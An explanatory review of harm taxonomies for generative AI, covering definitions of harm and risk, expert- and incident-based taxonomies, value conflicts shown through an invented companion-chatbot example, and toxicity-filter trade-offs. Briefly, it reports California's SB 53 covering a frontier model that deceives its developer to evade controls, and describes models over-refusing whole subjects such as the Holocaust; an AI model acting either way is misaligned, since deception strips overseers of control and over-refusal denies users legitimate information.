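# Harm taxonomies for generative AI and the problem of conflicting human values

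## What harm, risk and value conflict mean

A harm taxonomy sorts the ways a technology can hurt people into categories. Most have a few broad types at the top, narrower harms underneath, and a definition for each. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), for instance, lists the decline of one person's health under physical harm and damage to public health under harm to society and culture. Companies, universities, governments and volunteer groups have drawn up such taxonomies for artificial intelligence. Some are specific to generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video.

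People use harm taxonomies to decide what to test, report and forbid, so it matters who wrote them and on what grounds. This matters most when the people affected by a system want different things from it. A feature that comforts one person may expose another's private information, and a developer who finds both psychological harm and loss of privacy in a taxonomy still has to decide which is more important to prevent.

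There is no standard list of harms. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, say that writers on security, ethics and risk rarely define harm precisely enough for serious analysis. That is a little harsh, since published definitions are easy to find, although they do not match one another.

### The basic terms

This section defines a harm as an outcome that damages people or their interests, and a risk as a possible harm, judged by how likely it is and how bad it would be. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but doesn't specify how to combine the two. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, multiplies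 them. Multiplication makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 euros equal to a certain loss of 10 euros. Someone who would be ruined by losing 10,000 euros has good reason to reject that equivalence, so even choosing to multiply involves a judgement about what matters.

In safety engineering, whose vocabulary appears in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a "hazardous event" is the event that can cause that harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "hazard" more loosely, for any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives an example that helps distinguish hazard from risk. The hazard is a language model whose biased text harms some groups and favours others. The corresponding risk is graded "critical" because incitement or discrimination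 might injure several people.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Under these definitions, near misses are hazards.

Writers often confuse harms, risks and hazards. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, point to a Microsoft taxonomy that classes "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although an inadequate fail-safe causes no harm until something fails. Both work with AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and they object that the International AI Safety Report mislabels an AIAAIC taxonomy of harms as one of hazards. They also suspect that companies talk about risks to avoid talking about damage already done, but they offer no evidence for this. They themselves describe risks as negative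 impacts that "will occur", which leaves out the uncertainty that makes something a risk.

"Sociotechnical" describes whatever arises from a technical system together with its users, institutions and social setting. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) give the example of people who did not check legal cases invented by a chatbot before presenting them to a court. They count both the chatbot's error and the user's failure to check, and argue that the harm required both. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms*, emphasize power more. They argue that harms come from the interplay of technical components with existing social hierarchies, and that technical repairs alone cannot remedy them.

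A stakeholder is anyone who builds, deploys, uses or is affected by a system. An affected party is a person or group that the system affects, whether or not they use it. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish interacting stakeholders, who use or build the system on purpose, from non-interacting ones, such as a magazine that unknowingly receives machine-written stories.

### Three definitions of harm

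Shelby and colleagues define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation. Li and colleagues define a harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests". Abercrombie and colleagues define it as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties" resulting from the use of an AI, algorithmic or automation system.

Li and colleagues cite NIST alongside their definitions, but the wording on harm is not NIST's. NIST equates harm with negative impact, and counts the environment and the planet among those that can suffer it. On the narrower wording, a data centre that drains a river does harm only if some person has an interest in the river. (Li and colleagues do keep a category for environmental harm, so they presumably assume that somebody does.)

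The definitions differ on whether a deepfake, a synthetic image or recording of a real person, harms a subject who does not know about it. Suppose a humiliating fake image circulates in a group chat that its subject never sees. Li and colleagues' definition covers this case, because the subject's interests suffer as soon as the image spreads. The subject is also clearly a third party, and Abercrombie and colleagues list damage to reputation and loss of control over one's identity among their harms. Shelby and colleagues' definition, read literally, does not yet apply, because the subject has not experienced anything. Under that definition, the harm would begin when the subject found out, or when other people began to treat them differently.

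Another case gives the opposite result. A chatbot persuaded its user to have her dog put down. Li and colleagues could not establish whether this was the wrong decision, so they coded the worst possibility, that it was wrong and the user suffered badly as a result. That would be an adverse experience and would damage the user's interests. But a user is not a third party in the ordinary sense, so anyone reading Abercrombie and colleagues strictly would have to exclude the case.

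Both taxonomies cover more than their one-line definitions suggest. Shelby and colleagues include damage to whole social systems, which no single person experiences. Abercrombie and colleagues give teenage addiction to social media as an example of harm, and those teenagers are users, so by "third parties" they probably mean anyone other than the system's maker or operator. Someone drafting a contract or sorting reports in a hurry might rely on the definition alone and miss harms that the full taxonomy includes.

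The legal definition of an incident affects whether developers must report events that have not yet caused harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting rules. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property, and sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the type. California's SB 53 also covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one is harmed. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raise catastrophic risk. Going by the definitions alone, a developer might have to report such an event in California but not in the EU.

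### What people use a taxonomy for

The simplest use of a harm taxonomy is to help find risks. An engineer goes down the list and asks whether the product could cause each harm. Shelby and colleagues kept their main categories few because they were writing for practitioners who know little about harms.

The list then influences which tests are run. NIST advises organisations to list the risks first, then choose measurements, starting with the most significant risks, and to document any risk they cannot measure. A harm that nobody listed is therefore unlikely to be tested for.

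After release, people use the categories to sort what went wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues see an advantage in this, since one taxonomy can sort incidents by cause and another by the harm done. They worry more about conflicting legal definitions. A legal definition determines what a company must do, so governments must eventually reconcile the differences. CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023), a framework from a research centre at Georgetown University, lets users add categories and write definitions to suit their own purposes.

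Finally, a taxonomy and the incidents sorted under it can inform policy by giving regulators some idea of which harms to tackle first. Abercrombie and colleagues hope that journalists, teachers, campaigners and citizens with a complaint will also use their taxonomy.

All of this gives the people who write a taxonomy some power. Shelby and colleagues write that classification draws action towards some issues and away from others, and they acknowledge that the research behind their own categories reflects mainly Eurocentric worldviews.

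### Four kinds of value conflict

A value conflict occurs when stakeholders' values, or two values held by one person, call for different decisions. It differs from a dispute about facts. If two people disagree about how often a chatbot leaks data, counting the leaks may settle the dispute. If they accept the count but still disagree about what to do, the cause is probably their values. NIST makes a similar point about trade-offs, such as the one between privacy and accuracy. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to resolve it depends on the values involved.

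In this invented example, a company sells a companion chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Maya, who is sixteen, talks to it most evenings, and her father pays for it. Her classmate Jonas has never used it, but Maya has told it about his panic attacks, and the company's servers now hold a note of them.

The three of them may disagree about whether an outcome is a harm at all. Maya is attached to the chatbot and would miss it badly. Her father calls this dependence and thinks it is hurting her, while Maya calls it friendship. They agree on how many hours she spends and how she feels afterwards, so recording her evenings more closely would not settle the disagreement. Jonas's case raises the same question, because nobody has read the note and he does not know that it exists. He has not been harmed if harm requires a lived experience, but he has if damage to his interests is enough,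 because he has already lost some control over who holds information about his health.

People may also agree that two outcomes are harms but disagree about which is worse. Suppose the company could cut the chatbot's memory to one week. The chatbot might then miss that Maya has sounded more hopeless each month. With the longer memory, it keeps a detailed record of her private life that her father, or a thief, could read. Maya and her father think both outcomes are bad, but he is more afraid of the missed warning and she is more afraid of the record. Maya may also be torn, because she wants the chatbot to know her but does not want anyone to have a file on her.

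Researchers face this ranking problem too. Li and colleagues recorded at most two harms for each incident. When an incident had more, they kept the most severe, judged by the scale of the harmed stakeholder and the magnitude of the possible harm. This rule is sensible, but another might have kept different harms. For example, the OECD's *Name it to tame it* includes reversibility among the dimensions of harm, and a coder who gave reversibility the most weight might rank a lasting injury to one person above a passing nuisance to thousands.

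People can also disagree about whether one group's benefit justifies another's harm. Maya gets better conversation because the chatbot remembers Jonas, while Jonas gets nothing and is the one exposed. Even if everyone agreed on the size of her gain and his loss, they could still disagree about whether her gain can make up for his loss, or whether his lack of consent rules that out. Jonas's position is common. In most of the 499 reported incidents that Li and colleagues examined, the harm fell on stakeholders who had not interacted with the system, while the expected benefits of generative AI go mostly to those who do. Public reports probably overrepresent sensational cases, especially deepfakes, so the true share may well be lower.

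The last kind of conflict is over the threshold, the level at which a measured risk becomes unacceptable. Say the company's engineers estimate that each account has a one-in-10,000 chance of a leak in a given year. With a million accounts, about a hundred would leak each year. Maya accepts that risk. Her father wants the chance per account cut to one in a million, or about one leak a year across the whole service. Jonas, who gains nothing, sees no reason to accept any risk.

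Official guidance mostly doesn't set a threshold for harm or risk. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, and where no established guidelines exist, it asks organisations to define a reasonable one. That could change, since a revision is in progress, according to a note on NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a web excerpt from the framework. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction define what makes an incident serious. Sidhu and colleagues report that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act did include figures: death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version uses California's definition instead.

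A taxonomy most directly addresses whether something is a harm, because listing it classifies it as one. Ranking harms, weighing one person's gain against another's loss and setting a threshold all require further judgement, and someone has to have the authority to make it. Some people would give that authority to experts who review the research. Others would rely on recorded incidents, which they argue show what has actually gone wrong. Supporters of a common list want companies and regulators to use the same categories, whoever drew them up. Others would turn to users and affected people, who know what it is like to live with the system.

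These positions can be combined, and often are, but the choice between them matters for Jonas. Experts may think of his problem in general terms without knowing how much it would trouble him. An incident database will include it only if the note leaks and somebody reports the leak. A common list may have an entry for privacy without settling how much his privacy counts against Maya's comfort. A survey of the chatbot's users would include Maya but not Jonas.

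## Taxonomies that experts build from research literature

Experts could have foreseen Jonas's problem before anyone built the chatbot that keeps a note about him. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) warned that people might tell a human-like chatbot things they would normally keep private, and that others could then misuse that information. Most chatbots did not yet run on large language models (programs that learn to predict text), so the evidence came from simpler systems. In one study, people disclosed more to a chatbot that seemed human than to one that seemed like a machine.

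This kind of foresight is the strongest reason to have experts build a taxonomy from published research. An incident database includes a harm only after someone reports it, and by then the design may be hard to change. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a dilemma, because early assessments are less accurate than late ones but can do more to shape a technology.

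Some harms are also unlikely ever to be reported as incidents. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues gave the example of a model that uses passive verbs more often with women's names than with men's. Nobody would report any one of those sentences, because the pattern appears only when someone counts across many of them, and it takes some knowledge of gender stereotypes to think of counting. Drawing on a range of disciplines helps to identify such harms. The team collected risks from work on AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender studies, linguistics and the social study of technology, as well as from news reports, analyses by civil society groups and their own experience.

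### How well the early list has aged

The team wrote the 2021 report between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, but later researchers still build on its categories, among them the makers of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks.

The report sorts 21 risks into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and a mixed group covering automation, unequal access and the environment. It labels a risk "observed" if it is a well-documented problem that needs a remedy and some benchmark of acceptability, and "anticipated" if it needs more analysis to establish how likely it is. All four malicious uses (disinformation, fraud, harmful code, and surveillance and censorship) are labelled anticipated.

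Two years later, Weidinger and colleagues published a new taxonomy that gave an example of each risk and marked which examples were real. The real examples included scammers imitating the voices of people their victims trusted, propagandists setting up false news sites to influence elections, and a chatbot persuading someone to harm themselves. The example of an attack on government computer systems was still hypothetical.

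This record is good but easy to overrate. "Fraud" is a broad category, and almost any new means of communication attracts fraudsters. The 2021 report gives no probabilities, so nobody can check whether its authors thought fraud more likely than, say, censorship. The report also dealt only with language models and described the fraud as personalised email, whereas the later cases used imitated voices.

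The labels can also be puzzling. In 2021 the team marked environmental harm from running language models as observed, while admitting that robust data were lacking. The 2023 example of environmental damage, a rise in carbon emissions from widespread use, is marked as hypothetical. "Observed" sometimes seems to have meant that researchers agreed on how a harm would occur, even if nobody had measured it.

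### Turning publications into categories

A taxonomy of this kind depends on which publications its authors read and how they sorted them. Shelby and colleagues were unusually open about both. They did a scoping review, a systematic search to map what a field has written about a subject. Between February and July 2022 they searched a large index of computing research for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "allocative harm" and found 85 articles. They found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of relevant organisations. They discarded 38 that were off the subject or unavailable in full, which left 172.

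Two researchers separately recorded how each source defined or described harm. They gave each new concept a code and kept reading until they found no more. The team then merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped the rest by context. Where several terms were possible, they generally chose the one that was most common in the sources and broad enough to cover the others. They repeated the sorting three times and ended with five types of harm.

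| Type of harm | What goes wrong | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces the low standing of a social group | Stereotyping; demeaning, erasing or alienating a group; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural |
| Allocative | A system withholds resources or opportunities from marginalised groups | Loss of opportunity; economic loss |
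| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Alienation; extra labour; loss of the service or its benefits |
| Interpersonal | A technology damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self | Loss of agency; violence by means of technology; worse health and well-being; privacy violations |
| Social system | A technology damages society at large | Harms to information, culture, politics and civic life, the economy, and the environment |

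The third type is easiest to see in speech recognition. In one study that Shelby and colleagues cite, the word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. When the software gets that many words wrong, people have to take on the extra labour of changing how they talk, or stop using it.

Choosing terms by how often they appear is sensible for naming harms, but harder to justify when it also affects which harms get their own category. Researchers write most about what they have the money and interest to study, and a harm that a community widely complains about won't be counted if nobody has published on it. The team acknowledge that institutional priorities shape the literature, and that communities may describe harms differently from scholars. They suspect that research has covered cultural harms and quality-of-service harms too thinly. Their sources were mostly in English,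 which adds to the Eurocentric slant they admit.

The researchers asked four groups to check the taxonomy: product and program managers, software engineers, user researchers, and a group of AI ethicists and social scientists. They suggested sources, tried the taxonomy on real or imagined projects, and asked for clearer wording about whether a harm came from the system itself, existing social conditions or deliberate misuse. All four groups build or study technology for a living. They could judge whether "allocative harm" was a usable category, but someone who had been refused a mortgage by an algorithm might have understood the harm differently.

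For *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) brought together thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government for two workshops. The experts defined categories of social impact in one workshop and discussed whether the impacts could be measured in the other. Another thirty researchers joined a conference session in 2023, and over a year, thirty researchers reviewed the literature on each category.

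The other three teams had much less varied affiliations. The 2021 report's 23 authors all listed DeepMind as an affiliation, the 2023 paper's 13 authors all listed Google DeepMind, and nine of the scoping review's eleven authors listed Google. Their taxonomies include labour exploitation and environmental damage, which can reflect badly on a large AI company, so there is no obvious sign of self-protection. But the teams also drew on one another's work. The 2023 taxonomy combines several earlier ones, including those from the 2021 report and from Solaiman and colleagues. Agreement among the lists is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately.

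### What a list of risks leaves out

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues clearly stated the limits of their taxonomy. They left out superintelligence and any risk that depended on capabilities several years away. They mostly left out harm done while companies build models, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. They also left out benefits, but said that a full ethical evaluation would have to weigh benefits and risks together.

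Weidinger and colleagues' passage on artists shows why this matters. Suppose a model writes stories in the style of a living novelist that are close enough to the originals for readers to accept them as substitutes, but different enough not to infringe copyright. The novelist loses income, while people who could not afford the books have more to read. Weidinger and colleagues compare this to "patent-busting", in which a company sells a drug that does the same job as a patented one but is chemically different enough to be legal. The patent holder loses, but more patients get treatment. They say the distribution of harm and benefit "merits further consideration" but do not pursue it.

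Their list includes the novelist's loss, under "undermining creative economies", but not the readers' gain. Anyone who used only the list would have no benefit to weigh against the loss, so even a tiny loss would be too much. To weigh the two, they would need to know how many readers gain and how much those readers value the stories. A matching list of benefits could help with that, but it would not settle whether the gain justifies the loss, just as it would not for Maya and Jonas.

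Benefits appear in the 2021 taxonomy only in its last risk, which is that some people will lack the internet access, hardware or skills to benefit from language models. That is a harm only if the benefits are worth having, so the authors had to assume something about benefits to list it.

The omission can also spread from one taxonomy to the next. Shelby and colleagues illustrate economic loss with almost the same sentence about artists but leave out the point about wider access, so a practitioner who used only the later taxonomy would not learn that anyone gains.

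It is reasonable to list only risks, because companies already have a strong incentive to describe the benefits of their products, while someone has to look for the risks. Weidinger and colleagues also called for separate research on benefits. But marketing material and risk taxonomies use different categories and standards of evidence, so reading them side by side is not enough to weigh the benefits against the risks.

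### When preventing one harm causes another

Value conflicts also arise between two harms on the same list. The best example in the 2021 report is toxic language, which has no agreed definition but usually includes insults, threats and hate speech. To reduce it, developers often use a classifier, a program that scores text for toxicity. They can then remove high-scoring text from a model's training data or block it in the model's output.

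Toxicity classifiers make more mistakes with some people's language than with others'. Weidinger and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers wrongly flagged African American English. Shelby and colleagues add that classifiers are more likely to rate mentions of disability and LGBTQ identities as toxic. They link this to people's frequent use of these groups' names as insults, which classifiers have trouble distinguishing from ordinary uses.

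This can go unnoticed. Suppose a developer has 100,000 harmless posts, 90,000 in standard English and 10,000 in a minority dialect. The filter wrongly discards 2% of the standard posts (1,800) and 20% of the dialect posts (2,000). Losing 3.8% of the harmless posts overall seems a small loss for a cleaner model, but the developer has lost a fifth of the dialect posts, and a model that has seen less of a dialect will probably handle it worse.

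Weidinger and colleagues warn of this result in general terms, saying that a remedy for toxic speech can lower a model's performance for some social groups. They rely on two 2021 papers, by Welbl and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, and do not say how large the loss was. They also describe the danger of a model refusing whole subjects. A model that gives a blank response to a prompt about the Holocaust, because the word often appears near hate speech, is less useful to people who want to learn what happened.

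Speakers of the dialect may also be the most frequent targets of toxic text. The same filter then both helps and harms them, and they may well disagree about it. One person wants the abuse removed almost regardless of the side effects, while another is tired of software that treats their ordinary speech as abuse.

Better engineering could remove part of this conflict by making the classifier's mistakes equally rare in every dialect. But even a perfect classifier would need a rule for words like "queer", which was once widely a slur and is now a name that many people use for themselves. Some reclaimed slurs are acceptable from anyone, and others only from members of the group. A developer could adjust the filter to each user's identity, which the system would have to ask for or guess, but Weidinger and colleagues point out that this adjustment might cause stereotyping and privacy problems.

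They advise keeping all the risks in view and planning remedies together. This should help a developer notice the trade-off, but it does not help them choose between a strict filter and a gentle one.

Solaiman and colleagues include the labour of content moderation among their categories because developers often limit harmful output by paying people to review it. Those reviewers may spend their days looking at graphic violence or child abuse so that users do not have to. The 2021 report excluded annotators' working conditions, so a reader using it to balance toxicity against performance would overlook these workers, a third group with a stake in the decision.

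Two entries in the scoping review can also conflict, although Shelby and colleagues do not present them that way. They say that a system alienates people when it fails to acknowledge their membership of a social group, and that it harms people when it assigns them to a group without their knowledge or consent. For example, if software that describes photographs for blind users calls someone "a woman in a wheelchair", it has classified her without asking. If it calls her "a person", it may have left out something she considers important about herself. Asking her would solve the problem, but the software usually has only the photograph.

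The taxonomy does not help with this choice, and its authors did not intend it to. They do not rank the harms, they decline to give normative guidance on evaluating or controlling them, and they warn against using the taxonomy to calculate how harmful a system is overall. Two teams could therefore use the taxonomy carefully and still release products that make opposite choices.

Checking for unfairness can cause harm. To test whether a system works equally well for a minority, a developer has to know who belongs to it. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues noted that collecting this information may put people at risk or intrude on their privacy, and that some communities may not want to be part of an evaluation at all. Solaiman and colleagues similarly report that some researchers want AI to include more Indigenous languages, while some Indigenous groups have resisted such projects and see inclusion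 without consent as a harm.

### Whose culture a test measures

Solaiman and colleagues divide social impacts into those that can be measured in a base system and those that can be measured once people are using it. A base system is a model and its components before anyone has decided what to use it for. The seven categories for base systems are bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of data work and moderation. The five broader categories for systems in use are trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider ecosystem and environment.

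Privacy belongs on both sides of the division. Testers can prompt a base model and count how often it reveals a phone number from its training data. The effect on the person whose number is revealed has to be assessed separately. They might lose a job or their reputation, or nothing might happen, depending on who they are and who saw the number. Because the count is much easier to obtain, testers could easily treat it as a measure of the harm.

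Culture widens the gap, because what counts as offensive, sexual or violent varies from place to place. Solaiman and colleagues say that no generative system can be neutral or reflect truly universal values. Researchers can still look for a model's leanings by asking it about ethical dilemmas or disputed borders, or by comparing its answers with large studies of social attitudes such as the World Values Survey. But most of this work treats each country as a single culture. A model could match a country's average opinion exactly and still offend a minority there on every subject that matters to that minority.

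The social side of the taxonomy also covers this subject, under the heading of imposing norms and values. If a model works best in English and a company releases it where most people speak another language, people have a reason to switch to English. Over time, those who know no English fall further behind. A test for offensive output would not detect this harm, because none of the output is insulting.

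This taxonomy goes further on value conflict than the scoping review or the 2021 report. Solaiman and colleagues recommend remedies as well as measurements. They want developers to work with marginalised groups on moderation rules, to hire and properly pay a representative range of workers, and to respect a community's right to refuse. They also write that evaluations "cannot justify the rights-violating applications of generative AI", so even excellent test scores would not excuse such uses.

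The limit needs some defence, because people disagree about rights too. Anyone who says there are no universal values for a system to hold has to explain why a list of rights should apply everywhere. One possible answer is that people who disagree about humour, modesty and religion can still agree on a few prohibitions. That seems plausible for child abuse images, which the taxonomy also covers, but less so for surveillance, where governments and citizens often disagree about what security requires. Consulting marginalised groups may not settle disagreements either, since members of one group may want different things, as the speakers of the dialect did.

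### From a list to a test

The 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues moves from listing harms to measuring them. Six of its authors had worked on the 2021 report, and the new taxonomy again has six areas: toxic content and unfair portrayals of groups, false information, leaks of private or dangerous information, deliberate misuse, damage to people's autonomy, and harm to the economy and the environment. It adds images, sound and video, as well as the treatment of data workers. Its main new idea is that each area needs evaluation at three layers.

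The capability layer concerns the system and its parts. For misinformation, testers might ask a model questions that people often get wrong, or check its statements against Wikipedia, and count the errors. But a false output may be harmless, as in the paper's example of a video of a cat scuba diving, which nobody is likely to believe. A real photograph can also mislead people if somebody attaches it to a false claim.

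The human interaction layer concerns how the output affects people. Researchers can show participants real and synthetic material, ask which is which, and test whether their beliefs change. The results depend on the audience and the setting. For instance, people find emotional appeals more persuasive and believe false claims more readily when they see them repeatedly. Remedies also need testing at this layer, because there is some evidence that when a platform labels certain items as false, people become more inclined to believe the items without labels.

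The systemic impact layer concerns society, the economy and the natural environment. If synthetic material becomes common, people may stop trusting genuine evidence, including recordings of real abuses. No test of a single model or user could detect this loss of trust. Researchers would need to survey public trust over several years, and the full effect would show only after the system was in wide use. They can forecast it earlier, but with less confidence.

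Maya's chatbot could go through the same process. At the capability layer, testers would check whether the chatbot ever repeats to someone else what Maya told it about Jonas. At the human interaction layer, they might study whether its long memory leads her to confide more. At the systemic layer, researchers could ask whether teenagers become warier of one another once they know their friends' chatbots remember everything. Jonas matters at the capability and systemic layers, but a study at the human interaction layer could easily miss him, as a survey of users would.

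In practice, most tests were at the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative systems they could find up to October 2023. About three-quarters dealt with text, while four evaluations dealt with audio and none with video. Of 83 evaluations of representational harm, 17% looked at links between occupation and gender, treated as male or female. The figures are three years old, and the team did not claim to have found every evaluation, but the results suggest that researchers had tended to measure what was easiest to measure. Weidinger and colleagues note that companies announcing large models had mostly published capability tests, and that developers often reuse old tests when short of time.

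### Who decides what is good enough

Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluation is never value-neutral, because making a test requires value judgements at each stage. Evaluators first have to decide which harm deserves attention, which leaves less time for others. They then have to turn a broad idea such as "bias" into something countable, which means deciding which part of it matters most. If they combine the results into one score, they have to decide how many harmless posts it is worth losing to catch one toxic post. Finally, they compare the score with a standard of "safe enough" that does not come from the data.

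They treat some bad tests as failures of measurement rather than disagreements about values. They describe a test for stereotypes that relied on pairs of associated words, some of them innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". The test failed to measure what its makers wanted, and people with quite different politics could agree that a model does not insult Norwegians by linking them with salmon.

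Once everyone has accepted a definition of an error and a set of questions, anyone can count the errors, so "never value-neutral" does not mean that test results are just opinions.

Weidinger and colleagues had already raised the question of when a model is "fair enough" in their 2021 report. They argued that measurements are insufficient without a threshold, and that setting one clearly and accountably requires input from a broad range of stakeholders. They expected those stakeholders to disagree, since people have different ideas of what makes speech unacceptably toxic, and they called the choice between conflicting views a political question. They were also unsure whose views should count for a particular product, and how often to revise the answer as norms change. They wanted stricter standards where the stakes are higher, and accepted that a language model might be unable to meet them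 in some very high-stakes settings. They left the remaining questions to further research.

Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that thresholds are legitimate when they are set by suitable institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic institutions, and fair and inclusive deliberation centred on the people a system may affect. Developers should record the value judgements behind a test so that others can challenge them. Thresholds can also differ between products. The same rate of factual errors may be tolerable in a tool for writing fiction and unacceptable in one for reading the news.

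They also divided responsibility for evaluation among three groups. Model developers have the main responsibility for testing capabilities, companies that build products are best placed to study how people use them, and governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study the effects on society. They recommended keeping some tests secret from developers, who might otherwise train their systems to pass them. This arrangement gives companies less power to evaluate themselves, although they still run many of the tests that determine what outsiders learn.

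Of the four works, this one covers the most about how to settle a value conflict, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is what to do when expert groups, elected bodies and deliberating citizens are all legitimate and reach different answers. Suppose the company that makes Maya's chatbot asks whether it may accept a one-in-10,000 chance each year that an account will leak. A panel of security experts might say yes because comparable services do no better, while a citizens' assembly with a few people like Jonas in it might say no because the people in the leaked notes never agreed to any risk. Weidinger and colleagues do not say which answer the company should follow, and the methods that might help it choose come from other fields.

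## Taxonomies built from recorded incidents

A security panel and a citizens' assembly that disagree about Maya's chatbot could at least consult the same record of past failures elsewhere. By March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A taxonomy built from such records can show who was harmed, how the harm happened and how often people report it.

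Li and colleagues argue that anyone setting priorities needs to know how common a harm is and who is likely to suffer it. They think organisations need this information to follow NIST's advice to rank risks by projected impact. They complain that much of the earlier work on AI risks has little real-world evidence behind it and doesn't identify who gets hurt.

Incident records can also correct a list that experts drew up from the literature. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues treated impersonation as a kind of fraud. In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) looked at incidents involving synthetic speech and found that people also used impersonation to troll and to sway elections. Li and colleagues found a harm missing from the earlier taxonomies, which they named "overburdening ecosystems". Several magazines had received so many poor machine-written stories that they closed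 their online submissions, which hurt the editors and presumably human writers trying to sell stories.

### How volunteers built the AIAAIC taxonomy

Abercrombie and colleagues call their approach "outside-in" because the reports existed before the categories. The AIAAIC repository already held more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research and legal reports, and its old categories were no longer adequate. From June 2023, more than 25 volunteers answered an open call to write new ones. They met at least every two weeks and decided by "rough consensus", a rule borrowed from the engineers who set internet standards. It lets a group go ahead once it has dealt with every objection, even if some members still disagree.

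Besides drawing on incidents, the volunteers surveyed about 50 users of the repository, read earlier taxonomies, consulted human rights charters for their definitions and asked outside experts for comments. Their taxonomy therefore differs from the literature-based ones only in degree.

The final taxonomy has 69 specific harms under nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. One incident can involve several harms. Annotators label a harm "actual" if the public sources state that it occurred, and "potential" if they suggest it is reasonably likely.

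Unlike the Google and DeepMind teams, the group took no money from companies or governments. Its members included journalists, lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists from several countries. They wanted ordinary citizens to be able to use the taxonomy, but they had not yet tried it on anyone outside the group.

### Measuring agreement

Between February and April 2024 the volunteers made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. For each incident, their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how far annotators agree after allowing for chance:

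alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Suppose two annotators read ten incidents and decide whether each involves a loss of privacy. They disagree on two of the ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. Their twenty answers are split evenly, ten "yes" and ten "no". The expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from those twenty will differ. Whichever answer is drawn first, ten of the remaining nineteen are its opposite, so the chance is 10/19, or about 0.53. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.53, or about 0.62.

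If each annotator says "yes" only once, and about different incidents, they still differ on two incidents out of ten. But with two "yes" and eighteen "no" answers, the expected disagreement falls to about 0.19 and alpha to about −0.06. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these annotators do slightly worse than chance, although they give the same answer 80% of the time. Two people who nearly always say "no" will agree on most incidents even if they have no shared idea of what a loss of privacy is.

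The real calculation is more complicated, because the volunteers could choose several harms for one incident, but it makes the same comparison.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

Each week, the group looked for incidents that members had labelled differently and changed the taxonomy "to maximise consensus and efficiency". Abercrombie and colleagues treat the average alpha as a performance indicator that should rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improves. They doubt that it will ever reach 1, because of ordinary variation among annotators and new uses of AI. They don't mention that annotators might have different values.

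For many categories this hardly matters. Annotators could easily mix up the entries for personal and public health, for instance. If half of them choose the wrong one, the definitions probably need work, and clearer definitions will help anyone who later wants to file a complaint.

Other categories are harder to repair in this way. "Breach of ethics/values/norms" covers any actual or perceived violation of established societal values. If someone uses an image generator to make a satirical picture of a religious leader, one annotator may see a breach of values and another ordinary satire, even if both understand the definition. The entry for "historical revisionism" includes reinterpreting orthodox accounts of the past, which many historians would consider a normal part of their work.

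The group could raise alpha, the measure of agreement between annotators, by narrowing this category, for instance by counting only breaches of the law. But a believer offended by a lawful picture would then have no category to report it under. Alpha might also rise because volunteers who talk every fortnight pick up one another's habits, and that rise would be weak evidence of how strangers would use the taxonomy.

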